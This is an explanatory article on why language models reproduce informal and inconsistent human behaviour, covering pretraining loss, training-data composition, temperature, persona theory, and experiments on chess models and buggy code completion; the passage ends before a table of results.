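# Why language models reproduce the informal and inconsistent behaviour of human text

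## What pretraining teaches a model and what users ask of it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. The companies behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude build their models in two broad stages. The network first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, most of it written by humans, such as articles, arguments, recipes and program code. This stage is called *pretraining*. Developers then train the network to answer questions and carry out instructions, which is called *post-training*.

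Assistants sometimes behave less like software than users expect. A reply may be chatty in a formal setting, contradict its previous sentence, or include work that nobody requested, and the same question may get a different answer an hour later. Human writing is full of such behaviour, so models may have picked it up from people. Whether this explanation holds depends on what each stage of training rewards.

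### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents*, an introduction for researchers (Barolo, 2026). Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the document, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more likely given the same text.

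Take the sentence "I should of called." Suppose a half-trained model, given "I should", puts a probability of 0.7 on "have" and 0.01 on "of". The writer wrote "of". The penalty at this step is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the actual token, −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If the writer had put "have", the penalty would have been only about 0.36. The *cross-entropy loss* is the average of these penalties over a text of *T* tokens:

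$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position *t*, and the bar means "given everything before it". If the model gave 0.02 to "should", 0.01 to "of", 0.05 to "called" and 0.4 to the full stop, the loss over those four tokens is about 3.1. Developers often report the loss as *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the loss. In the example it is about 22, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 22 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats the two measures as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

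Nothing in the formula refers to grammar, truth or usefulness. For this sentence the right prediction is the mistake.

A model must learn grammar and facts to predict published text well, because most of that text is grammatical and much of it is correct. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model needs the procedure for long multiplication to continue accurately. To continue a forum thread, it needs some representation of the participants, including their aims, temperaments and ways of writing. Pretraining teaches a model both arithmetic and how an irritated stranger argues online because both help it predict text.

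### What the collection contains

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish their training text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the collection behind the institute's Olmo 3 models. Of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the pretraining mix, 76% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Scientific papers and other academic PDFs supply about 14%, code from GitHub 7%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

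The category "web pages" includes many kinds of text. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned sample of 200 billion Common Crawl tokens by type of page. Personal blogs made up the largest share, at 22.9%. Product pages made up 11.5%, news articles 9.0%, and comment sections and discussion forums 8.3%. These shares are estimates, because a small classifier assigned the labels. It was trained to imitate a much larger language model and matched that model's confident labels about 92% of the time. Errors of that size would not change the general picture.

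The mix also depends on filtering, which developers do heavily. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering out spam, adult content, repetitive text, documents of unusual length and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then scored the remaining documents for quality, discarded the low-scoring ones and repeated the best up to seven times.

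How a filter defines quality affects the style of the text it keeps. Wettig and colleagues compared two widely used filters. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a language model would rate as educational. DCLM-fasttext keeps pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives Wettig and colleagues' figures for the percentage of each kind of page before and after filtering.

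| Kind of page | Cleaned web text | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Fiction, poems and lyrics | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Technical documentation | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

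One filter roughly halves the share of comment sections, while DCLM-fasttext raises it by half. A likely reason for the rise is that DCLM-fasttext's reference set also includes ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from the forum site Reddit. Two developers can therefore both say that they trained on high-quality web text even if their training data contained quite different amounts of casual talk. Wettig and colleagues point out that the categories also do not record how many misspellings or factual errors a page has.

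Code repositories contain programmers' comments, abandoned attempts and bugs alongside working code, and *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examines the security vulnerabilities hidden in collections of such repositories. Some pretraining collections also include forum text as a separate source. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that Reddit accounted for 2.9% of tokens and code for 13.4% in Dolma, an older collection from the Allen Institute.

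The public knows much less about the leading commercial models. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Anthropic (2026) states that it collected data for a sister model, Claude Opus 5, from March 2024 to July 2026, and that its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data". Because of synthetic data, a model trained in 2026 has learned partly from the output of earlier assistants, so it may have picked up a trait of human text from that output rather than directly from human writing.

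### From base model to assistant

Researchers call the product of pretraining a *base model*. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, explains that a base model continues the user's text rather than answering it. Given "What is the capital of Portugal?", a base model may well produce "Lisbon", but it may also produce "What is the capital of Spain?", because questions in human documents often come in lists.

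The simplest remedy changes only the model's input. Developers format it as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", put the request in the user's part, and let the model write the Assistant's next line. Early versions began with sample conversations; Marks and colleagues mention one with fourteen, in each of which the Assistant behaves helpfully. The model is still predicting how a document continues, but a helpful reply is now the likely continuation. Statisticians call this *conditioning*, which means narrowing a probability distribution using what is already known. Today's products still use the dialogue format, and post-training changes how the model writes the Assistant's replies.

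Post-training usually starts with *fine-tuning* on worked examples. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, so the model is still learning to imitate text, but from a much smaller and better-behaved collection. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the effect as eliciting and formatting abilities the model already has, more than adding new ones.

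Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces a complete output, receives a score for it, and training raises the probability of high-scoring outputs. The score may represent human preferences, or it may come from an automatic check of whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer matches the known one. Training now maximises the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$, where the outputs *x* come from the model itself, so there is no longer a human-written next token to match. Developers typically alternate between such techniques and testing until the model meets their specification, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

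Pretraining takes much longer than post-training, at least where the figures are public. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss at Anthropic measures how well the raw model compresses text, while the reinforcement-learning stage teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

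The boundary between the stages has blurred, though, which makes it harder to tell which stage a habit came from. Many developers now end pretraining with *midtraining*, a shorter run on selected text. Olmo 3's midtraining mix has 100 billion tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues label more than half of them synthetic. About 6% are instructions with responses, and another 8% or so are step-by-step reasoning, much of it generated by other models. Nearly 6% are question-and-answer items derived from Reddit, which presumably keep the forum's facts but lose most of its style. The Olmo 3 base model has therefore already been trained on many assistant-like documents before post-training begins, so a habit found in the base model may not have come from people.

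Human influence does not stop at the boundary either. People write some of the worked examples, and people choose between the answers.

### What users expect

Suppose a teacher gives an assistant forty essays and a marking scheme. The teacher wants the assistant to carry out the scheme with the consistency people take for granted in a spreadsheet. It should apply the same standard to the last essay as to the first, return only grades, and give the same grade both times if the teacher accidentally submits an essay twice.

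Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people wrote next. Text collected from the web includes grading by strict and lenient markers and both careful and hasty reviews, and pretraining treats all of it as correct output. Post-training pushes the model towards carrying out instructions, but it starts from a network that has learned to continue all of these kinds of text.

Complaints that assistants are "too human" tend to treat four different departures from the ideal as one, and all four can occur in the marking job.

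*Informal register* concerns how an answer is worded. The teacher asked for a formal comment and got "honestly, this one kind of rambles", though the grade may be sound. *Variation between answers* appears only when a request is repeated, as when the same essay gets a B on Monday and a C on Tuesday. Some of this variation arises because the software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls the draw. At 1, the draw follows the learned probabilities, and lower values make the likeliest tokens even more likely to be chosen. A human marker can give the same inconsistent grades, but for quite different reasons.

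*Contradiction within one answer* can be seen in a single run. The comment praises the essay's clear thesis, then takes off marks because the essay has no thesis. Marks and colleagues report a starker case, in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, replied that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologised. They note that people on the internet rarely reverse themselves like this over simple facts. Their best guess is that the model had learned two conflicting things about the Assistant: that it tends to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, and that it is knowledgeable. If they are right, the model did not copy this contradiction from human writers.

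The last is *straying from the task*. The teacher asked for a grade, and the assistant rewrote the essay's conclusion. A response like this can be formal, stable in its judgement and coherently reasoned, and still not give the user what they asked for.

The four can occur separately, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. For example, if a study found that models write casually, we could infer very little from it about whether they mark consistently.

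Language models also make some odd mistakes that they didn't learn from people. They long miscounted the letters in "strawberry", which Barolo attributes to tokens, because the network receives chunks of words and never the individual letters. People make spelling mistakes too, but not for this reason.

Today's assistants often write more formally and uniformly than people do in their ordinary prose, so the casualness that human text is supposed to explain is often missing. Developers also partly choose how a model writes. The Olmo team adjusted the preference data for one version of its model to encourage concise replies, and Anthropic's *The persona selection model* acknowledges that the company trains Claude to be conversational and warm. The same article argues that human-like behaviour is nevertheless the default, and that developers do not have to work to instil it. Its theory is that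 pretraining teaches a model many *personas*, or characters it can write as, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. This is a developer's judgement about its own systems. Post-training evidently removes or hides much of the human manner in the pretraining text, and this account leaves open which human traits survive and why.

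## Theory: why fitting human text reproduces human variation

The loss function alone explains part of this behaviour. A model that minimised cross-entropy loss would reproduce the spread of behaviour among the people who wrote its training text, including their careless work. The persona theory builds on the same mathematics with a claim about what kind of thing the network has learned to imitate.

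### The predictor with the lowest loss

Suppose that several authors wrote a collection of documents. Author $a$ wrote a share $\pi_a$ of them and, after the text $h$, writes the token $y$ next with probability $p_a(y \mid h)$. A reader picks up an unsigned document and reads as far as $h$. The chance that $y$ comes next is

$$q(y \mid h) = \sum_a w_a(h)\, p_a(y \mid h), \qquad w_a(h) = \frac{\pi_a\, p_a(h)}{\sum_b \pi_b\, p_b(h)}$$

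where $p_a(h)$ is the probability that author $a$ would have written $h$ in the first place. The weight $w_a(h)$ comes from Bayes' rule. It is the author's share of the collection, corrected for how well the text so far fits that author.

A model that assigns the probability $p(y \mid h)$ to each token pays an average penalty of

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid h) \ln p(y \mid h) = -\sum_y q(y \mid h) \ln q(y \mid h) + \sum_y q(y \mid h) \ln \frac{q(y \mid h)}{p(y \mid h)}$$

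The term with only $q$ measures how unpredictable the authors are, and no model can reduce it. The remaining term is never negative and is zero only when $p$ equals $q$ for every token. So the predictor with the lowest loss is the average of the authors' distributions, weighted by each author's probability given the text so far.

*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives the same result for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In this version, a hidden source, picked at random, generates a whole sequence. The source can be anything that assigns probabilities to next tokens, so it doesn't have to be an author. The result is exact for a network with unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect training, and real networks approximate it.

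Averaging the probabilities of different authors' text preserves their separate styles rather than blending them. If half the authors write "colour" and half write "color", the model writes each spelling half the time. Each token it writes also becomes part of the text it conditions on, which changes how much weight each author gets. After "colour", British authors get more weight, so "favourite" becomes more likely than "favorite".

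### Careful and hurried programmers

A function that averages a list of numbers will divide by zero on an empty list unless the code handles that edge case. In an invented collection of such functions, careful programmers wrote 60% and handled the empty list 90% of the time. Hurried programmers wrote the other 40% and handled it 30% of the time. If the context gives no clue about the author, the lowest-loss model handles the empty list with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, which is 66%.

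Pretraining would penalise a model for doing better than that. At this step, the average penalty is 0.64 for a model that assigns a probability of 0.66 to handling the case, and 0.85 for one that assigns 0.90, as though every programmer were careful.

If the ideal model writes the function twice, the two versions will handle the empty list differently 2 × 0.66 × 0.34, or 45%, of the time. A careful programmer who wrote the function twice would produce conflicting versions only 18% of the time, and a hurried one 42%. The model is less consistent than either because its two samples can resemble different kinds of programmer, and each kind also varies by chance. A user who compares the model with one human colleague may therefore find it erratic even if it has copied its authors perfectly.

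If a sloppy line appears above the function, perhaps an abandoned attempt with the comment "fix later", and hurried programmers are four times as likely as careful ones to write such a line, the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become proportional to 0.6 × 1 and 0.4 × 4. The author is now 27% likely to be careful and 73% likely to be hurried, so the model handles the empty list only 46% of the time. In a plainly careful file, it would still do so 90% of the time. The missing check is an *imitative error*, a mistake that a model makes because it was common in the text it learned from, not because the model lacks the ability to avoid it. The arithmetic is the same if the model wrote the sloppy line itself.

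This updating also makes a single answer more consistent. Suppose the function has another edge case, with the same rates for both kinds of programmer. The model handles that case 79% of the time if it handled the empty list, and 41% of the time if it skipped it. As an answer from the ideal predictor gets longer, it looks more and more like the work of one programmer, while separate answers can look like the work of different ones. So the mixture formula explains variation between answers much better than contradiction within one. This kind of averaging would not produce Claude Haiku 4.5's reversal over 3 + 5 unless a fair number of authors wrote that way.

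### Sampling and the best author

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when a model can outperform everyone whose text it learned from. They give each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x, y)$, and compare the model's average reward $R$ with that of its best author. In their setting each of $k$ authors is equally likely to answer any prompt, so the lowest-loss model $\hat{p}$ is a plain average. Its expected reward is

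$$R(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y r(x,y)\, \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R(p_i) \le \max_i R(p_i)$$

Averaging the authors' probabilities also averages their rewards, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. A model sampled at temperature 1, which leaves its learned probabilities unchanged, therefore cannot beat its best author. The same is true of a weighted average with fixed weights, which is why the 66% in the programming example had to fall between 30% and 90%.

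The condition about fixed weights matters a great deal, because real authors choose their subjects. Zhang and colleagues note that the result may fail once the weights depend on the prompt, and Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, work out what the model then needs. For two authors $a$ and $b$, where $r_x$ is an author's expected reward on prompt $x$ and $g$ is the probability that the author is the one writing about $x$, the model can beat both only if

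$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

In words, each author must tend to write more about the subjects they are better at. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If nine out of ten texts on each subject come from the specialist, the lowest-loss model scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%, at temperature 1.

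That is a large exception, and it explains how a model that only imitates can answer more questions correctly than any one person. But the original proof still applies to each prompt separately. On a given legal question, the model's expected reward is a weighted average of the lawyer's and the cryptographer's, so it is no higher than the lawyer's. Subject matter also does little to distinguish careful authors from hurried ones, because both write about the same things. To distinguish them, the model depends on whatever signs of care the text so far contains.

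### Low temperature as a majority vote

When the temperature is lowered, the software no longer follows the learned probabilities. A temperature of $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so 0.66 becomes 0.436 and 0.34 becomes 0.116 before rescaling. The model then handles the empty list 0.436 / (0.436 + 0.116), or 79%, of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same limit.

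Zhang and colleagues interpret always choosing the likeliest output as a majority vote among the authors. Their theorem states that if this would beat the best author, then so would sampling at every temperature below some threshold. In the programming example, the model handles the empty list more often than the careful programmers do at temperatures below about 0.3. Zhang and colleagues also found the effect in models they trained on chess games.

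A model fitted to human text learns from all of an author's attempts, not just the author's most frequent answer. Suppose one author gives wrong answer A 60% of the time and the right answer 40%, and another gives wrong answer B 60% of the time and the right answer 40%. Each author is usually wrong, but when their answers are averaged, the right answer has 40% and each wrong answer has 30%, so a model that fits this average is always right at very low temperature. This also works with a single author if their mistakes are random, because the mistakes are spread over many outputs while the correct output recurs.

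All of this depends on the errors being scattered. For example, five specialists might face a question with ten possible answers, where the one who knows the subject is always right and the other four guess at random. The right answer then has 28% of the probability and each wrong answer has 8%, so the right answer wins the vote. If the four share a misconception instead, their wrong answer has 80%, and lowering the temperature makes the model repeat it every time. Abreu and colleagues expect this to be common, since people outside a field often make the same mistakes about it.

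An apparently careless author has the same effect as a shared misconception. The table gives the probability that the model handles the empty list.

| Text above the function | Author is careful | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clue | 60% | 66% | 79% | 100% |
| One sloppy line | 27% | 46% | 43% | 0% |

After the sloppy line, low temperature makes the model worse. Near zero, it never handles the empty list, whereas even the hurried programmers did so 30% of the time. The model infers only that the author is probably hurried, but low temperature turns this moderate inference into a fixed rule. A developer who lowers the temperature to get consistency will remove scattered errors, but will also make the model follow more rigidly whatever the prompt suggests about the author's standards.

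The example assumes that a single token decides whether the function handles the case. Software applies temperature to one token at a time, so when many tokens together decide the outcome, applying temperature only roughly resembles a vote on whole answers.

### From authors to personas

The components of the mixture could be topics, file formats or websites, since the derivation doesn't require them to be people. The claim that the components are largely *characters* came from people who worked with early base models, and *Simulators* is one of its best-known statements.

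*Simulators*, an essay published by the pseudonymous writer janus in September 2022, describes the goal of predictive training as "Bayes-optimal conditional inference", which is the mixture formula in words. The essay distinguishes the network, which it calls a simulator, from the characters whose words the network produces, which it calls simulacra. It compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern both a person with plans and a rock without any, and which do not have the person's goals. Similarly, a network can produce the lines of two characters who want opposite things.

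It follows that a better predictor need not produce better characters. People are forgetful and inconsistent, and a stronger model predicts them more accurately. The programming example shows how this can look from the user's side. A weak model that fails to notice the sloppy line goes on handling the empty list 66% of the time, while a stronger one notices it and drops to 46%. More pretraining has produced worse code, because it has produced better imitation. (On most tasks the gain in knowledge presumably outweighs this.)

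Marks and colleagues named the persona selection model in February 2026 but do not claim the idea is original. They list janus, Andreas (2022), Shanahan and colleagues (2023) and several later writers as forerunners, and credit Andreas and janus with the idea that predicting text involves modelling an agent behind it. In their example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story about Linda, who asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the continuation, David secretly wants the job himself and writes a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that to write this continuation, the model has to represent what each character wants and believes, and something about the story's implied author.

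On this theory, the personas a model learns in pretraining draw on real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. A user of the finished product mostly talks to one of them, the Assistant, which post-training has refined. One can predict what the product will do by asking what the Assistant, as the model represents it, would do.

Marks and colleagues describe the result of post-training as a distribution over possible Assistants, which the conversation narrows further. If a post-trained model still assigns some probability to a hurried Assistant, a hurried prompt can raise that probability. On this account, some human unevenness survives because post-training narrows the range of personas without reducing it to one.

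The mixture formula implies that any model with low enough loss will behave like a weighted average of the writers in its training data, whatever goes on inside it. The persona account adds that the network contains reusable representations of kinds of people and uses them to write the Assistant's replies. A model could reach the same loss on the same text with many narrower habits instead.

### Fine-tuning as conditioning

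In a stricter version of the theory, post-training only changes the weights on hypotheses about the Assistant. Hypotheses that predicted the response in a training example gain weight, and those that predicted something else lose it, much as in Bayes' rule. Fine-tuning then has the same effect as a very long and informative prompt.

In the programming example, suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on functions that handle the empty list. Careful programmers are three times as likely as hurried ones to write such a function, so each example triples the odds that the Assistant is careful. The odds start at 1.5 to 1 and reach 40.5 to 1 after three examples, at which point the model handles the empty list 89% of the time. Further examples bring this rate closer to 90% but never past it, because conditioning can only select among the authors that pretraining supplied, and none of them is better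 than the careful programmers. Real collections of text are much more varied, so a developer might reach 99% by selecting a rare and very meticulous kind of author.

Conditioning would also have side effects. If hurried programmers tend to write curt comments, then training on functions without the check should make the model's comments curter, even if no training example contained a comment. A method that changed only the trained behaviour would not affect the comments. For an experimenter, the most useful feature of the strict version is that it predicts changes in untrained behaviour.

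Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version somewhat too strong, partly because of a coin-flip experiment. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that assigned one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, and had the model continue the message from the point where the coin lands. In one version, heads led to a probability problem about dice, a kind of task the model tends to choose, and tails to a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" with a probability of 88% and "tails" with 1%. Across fifty versions, the post-trained model favoured whichever result led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

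A pure predictor should not let the Assistant's character affect its predictions about a user's coin, because that character is no evidence of how the coin will land. Marks and colleagues mention a milder explanation, that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes, but conditioning alone would not produce that change either. They also cite work by Donoway and colleagues (2025), in which small models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. Selecting among existing personas cannot explain a skill that none of them had. The weaker theory is consistent with both results, because it allows post-training to teach the Assistant new things.

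### Errors that need no persona

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, also begin from the fact that models learn to predict text, but they explain errors without any authors. ("Autoregression" is the technical term for predicting each word from the words before it.) By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

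In a task with only one right answer, $P(\text{output})$ should not matter, because the other factor is zero for every wrong answer. But a trained network estimates that factor imprecisely, so several candidates remain possible. How common each candidate is in text then influences which one the network outputs.

Their main example is a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. In one message, people's names were "chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". To use invented numbers, this could happen if the model's reading of the letters favoured "chanted" by 50 to 1, but "changed" was 200 times as common in sentences like that. The combined odds would then be 4 to 1 for the wrong word.

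Accuracy also depends on how common the *task* is. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 places are the most frequent on the web, and GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages that used them, but less than 3% of those with any other shift. It once answered a message shifted by 10 places with a passage from *Hamlet*. Several models also counted words more accurately when the total was a multiple of ten, since round numbers appear more often in text. The probability of the input affected accuracy much less, except in recalling the birthdays of public figures, where a model must have seen the fact to know it.

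McCoy and colleagues ran all these tests at temperature 0, so random sampling cannot have caused the errors.

Someone who can undo a shift of 13 letters can usually undo a shift of 12, so a model that does better at 13 does not seem to be copying human behaviour. McCoy and colleagues conclude that researchers should not evaluate models as if they were people. They did not test people on the same tasks, though, and they point out that people also read likely sentences more easily and do better at practised tasks, but they suspect that the effect is weaker in people.

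Training a model to reason does not remove the pattern entirely. In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of o1, the first of OpenAI's models trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It had far less trouble with rare versions of tasks than earlier models had, until the researchers made the tasks harder. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either first or second letters, but used many more tokens for the rarer, second-letter version. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The argument about noisy estimates does not depend on the scores, and it implies that errors will be concentrated among rare answers wherever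 a model still makes errors.

Marks and colleagues suggest that such mistakes come from the limits of the model that writes the Assistant. If a novelist believes that water boils at 50°C, a brilliant scientist in the novel will believe it too. Likewise, they suggest, the Assistant miscounts letters because the model cannot count them. This explanation is plausible for each case, and both accounts could then be true, with personas governing what the model attempts and text probability governing where it fails. But if we attribute every inhuman mistake to a limit of ability, no mistake can count as evidence against the persona theory.

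The two accounts make different predictions in some situations, such as when a file is plainly written by a careful programmer but the correct check for an empty list requires unusual code. If the apparent author matters more, the model should usually write the check. If the commonness of the text matters more, the model should write a familiar but wrong version, however careful the surrounding code looks. Ordinary files don't separate the two accounts very well, because careless code tends to follow other careless code. After a sloppy line, both accounts predict that a missing check is more likely, one because the author seems hurried and the other because such text is more common there.

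### Imperfect fit and further training

No real model reaches the minimum of the loss, and the mathematics does not determine how a model will fall short. It may be too uniform because it cannot tell careful files from hurried ones, or too variable because it overreacts to small cues. The formula also gives no prediction for prompts that none of the authors could have answered. Abreu and colleagues describe a model that combines a fact known to one author with a fact known to another to answer a question that neither could. Whether a network does this depends on how it generalises, which its loss on the training text does not measure.

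Developers also choose how heavily to weight each document, so text by the same people can produce quite different base models. The Olmo team repeated its best documents up to seven times. If a developer repeated every file by the careful programmers in the example seven times, their share would rise from 60% to 91%, and the base model would handle the empty list 85% of the time instead of 66%.

Reinforcement learning replaces the target of matching human text with that of maximising expected reward. A model does this by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, so the ideal result has no variation except between outputs that score equally well. If the automatic tests include an empty list, the ideal model handles it every time, however often the code in the pretraining data fails to. If the tests leave it out, both versions of the function earn the same reward, so the reward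 does not directly move the model from 66%. Training on other behaviour may still move it by making the Assistant more careful in general, but experiments are needed to show how far.

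## Experiments on chess, code and factual questions

When a model gives a wrong answer, it may be copying people who got it wrong, or it may be unable to do better. Researchers can test this on tasks with a known right answer by changing something that adds no knowledge, such as the temperature or the quality of the text before the answer. If the answers improve, the model was already able to do better.

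### Chess models trained on weak players

Chess suits such experiments because every regular player on Lichess, a free chess website, has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. Zhang and colleagues drew on about a billion Lichess games from 2023 to test their theorem that low-temperature sampling works like a majority vote. They trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit: 1000, 1300 or 1500.

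Each model had 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards. It learned to predict the next character in game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without being given a picture of the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Zhang and colleagues then rated each model from 300 games against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, set to three reduced levels.

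At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most likely move, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded those limits only at low temperatures. Lowering the temperature adds no chess knowledge, so the weaker play at temperature 1 shows that the models were reproducing their players' blunders along with their good moves.

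Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games by the 1000 model. Near-zero temperature raised this chance by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the way weak players tend to lose, playing sensibly for a while and then blundering at a critical moment. Near-zero temperature also made the model choose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time instead of 23%.

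The 1500 model did not play better than the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were not diverse enough. In positions that came up more than 100 times, they found that players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose. In their view, a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, which a vote can cancel, but a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player with random mistakes. Presumably most players rated 1500 make the same mistakes, which a vote cannot correct.

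Another possible explanation is that a network this small cannot play much better than 1500 without seeing the board. Two models trained on different players both stopped at about that level. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model of the same size on games with an average rating of 1690. It scored 64% against a version of Stockfish rated at roughly 1300, which corresponds to a rating of about 1400. The comparison is inexact because the rating scales differ slightly and Karvonen used far fewer games. But if there is such a ceiling, lack of ability held back the 1500 model, and its result is weak evidence about diversity.

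### Why a scrambled board lowers play

Karvonen mainly studied what such a model represents internally. He trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to a network's internal activity, to tell whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the same method on a network with random parameters. The model had never been given a rating, but it had apparently learned to estimate skill because strong and weak players make different moves. In the mixture formula, this estimate corresponds to the weight on each kind of author.

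To find out whether the model used the estimate, Karvonen averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He then added the difference to the network's activity while it played, a technique that researchers call *steering*. He tried this from the normal starting position and from boards that he had scrambled with 20 random moves. The table gives the larger model's score against the weakest level of Stockfish as a percentage, with a draw counting as half a win. (Stockfish searched less here than in the games that produced the 64%.)

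| Starting position | No change | Skill pattern added | Skill pattern subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal board | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

Scrambling the board cut the model's score from 69.6% to 16.7%, and adding the skill pattern then raised it by a factor of 2.6. Random moves should hurt both sides about equally, but the model does worse than Stockfish afterwards because it predicts how the game record continues, while Stockfish looks for the best move in the current position. Twenty random moves look like the work of two very bad players, who usually go on to make more bad moves. When Karvonen ran the probe on 4,000 scrambled games, it classed 99.4% as low-skill. The random moves have the same effect as the sloppy line in the programming example.

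The skill pattern recovered half of the 53 points that the model lost through scrambling. Imitation caused that half of the loss, since the model could play better from the same positions. The cause of the other half is less clear. Scrambled positions rarely occur in human games, so the model may be less able to play them well, or the skill pattern may be too crude to correct the whole loss.

On a normal board, adding the same pattern raised the score by less than 3 points. Karvonen's explanation is that the training games were already better on average than the model could manage, so its play was limited by its ability, and raising its estimate of the players' skill could help little. The large drops after subtracting the pattern are weaker evidence than the gains, because there are many ways to make a network play worse. Karvonen did, however, check that more than 98% of the model's moves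 remained legal.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, gave a model the players' ratings directly. (This is a different team from the one that trained models on weak players.) Their model, Allie, learned from 91 million game records, each starting with both players' ratings. When set to match its opponent's strength, Allie played at 1134 against people rated 1100 and at 2136 against people rated 2500. The same network can therefore play like a beginner or a strong club player, depending on the rating it is given.

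With a stated rating of 2500 and the likeliest move chosen every time, Allie reached only 2260 against players rated 2500. It reached 2528 once the researchers added a search that simulated about 50 continuations per move on average, and more in positions where a person would think for longer. The shortfall without search came from a lack of ability, unlike Allie's weak play against beginners, which was imitation. Experts calculate ahead, and a network that predicts moves directly seems unable to match the results of that calculation.

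### Completing code that contains a bug

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a programming experiment that superficially resembles the one with the scrambled chessboard. The researchers gave models a description of a function and its opening lines, then ran the completed function against a set of tests. In some trials they reversed one operator in the opening lines. One function, for example, should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, and the altered version subtracts each deposit instead of adding it.

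They also built a more realistic set of tasks from programming contests, pairing a user's rejected program with the same user's accepted one. The table shows what percentage of the programs completed by CodeGen-2B-mono, a 2-billion-parameter model, passed all the tests.

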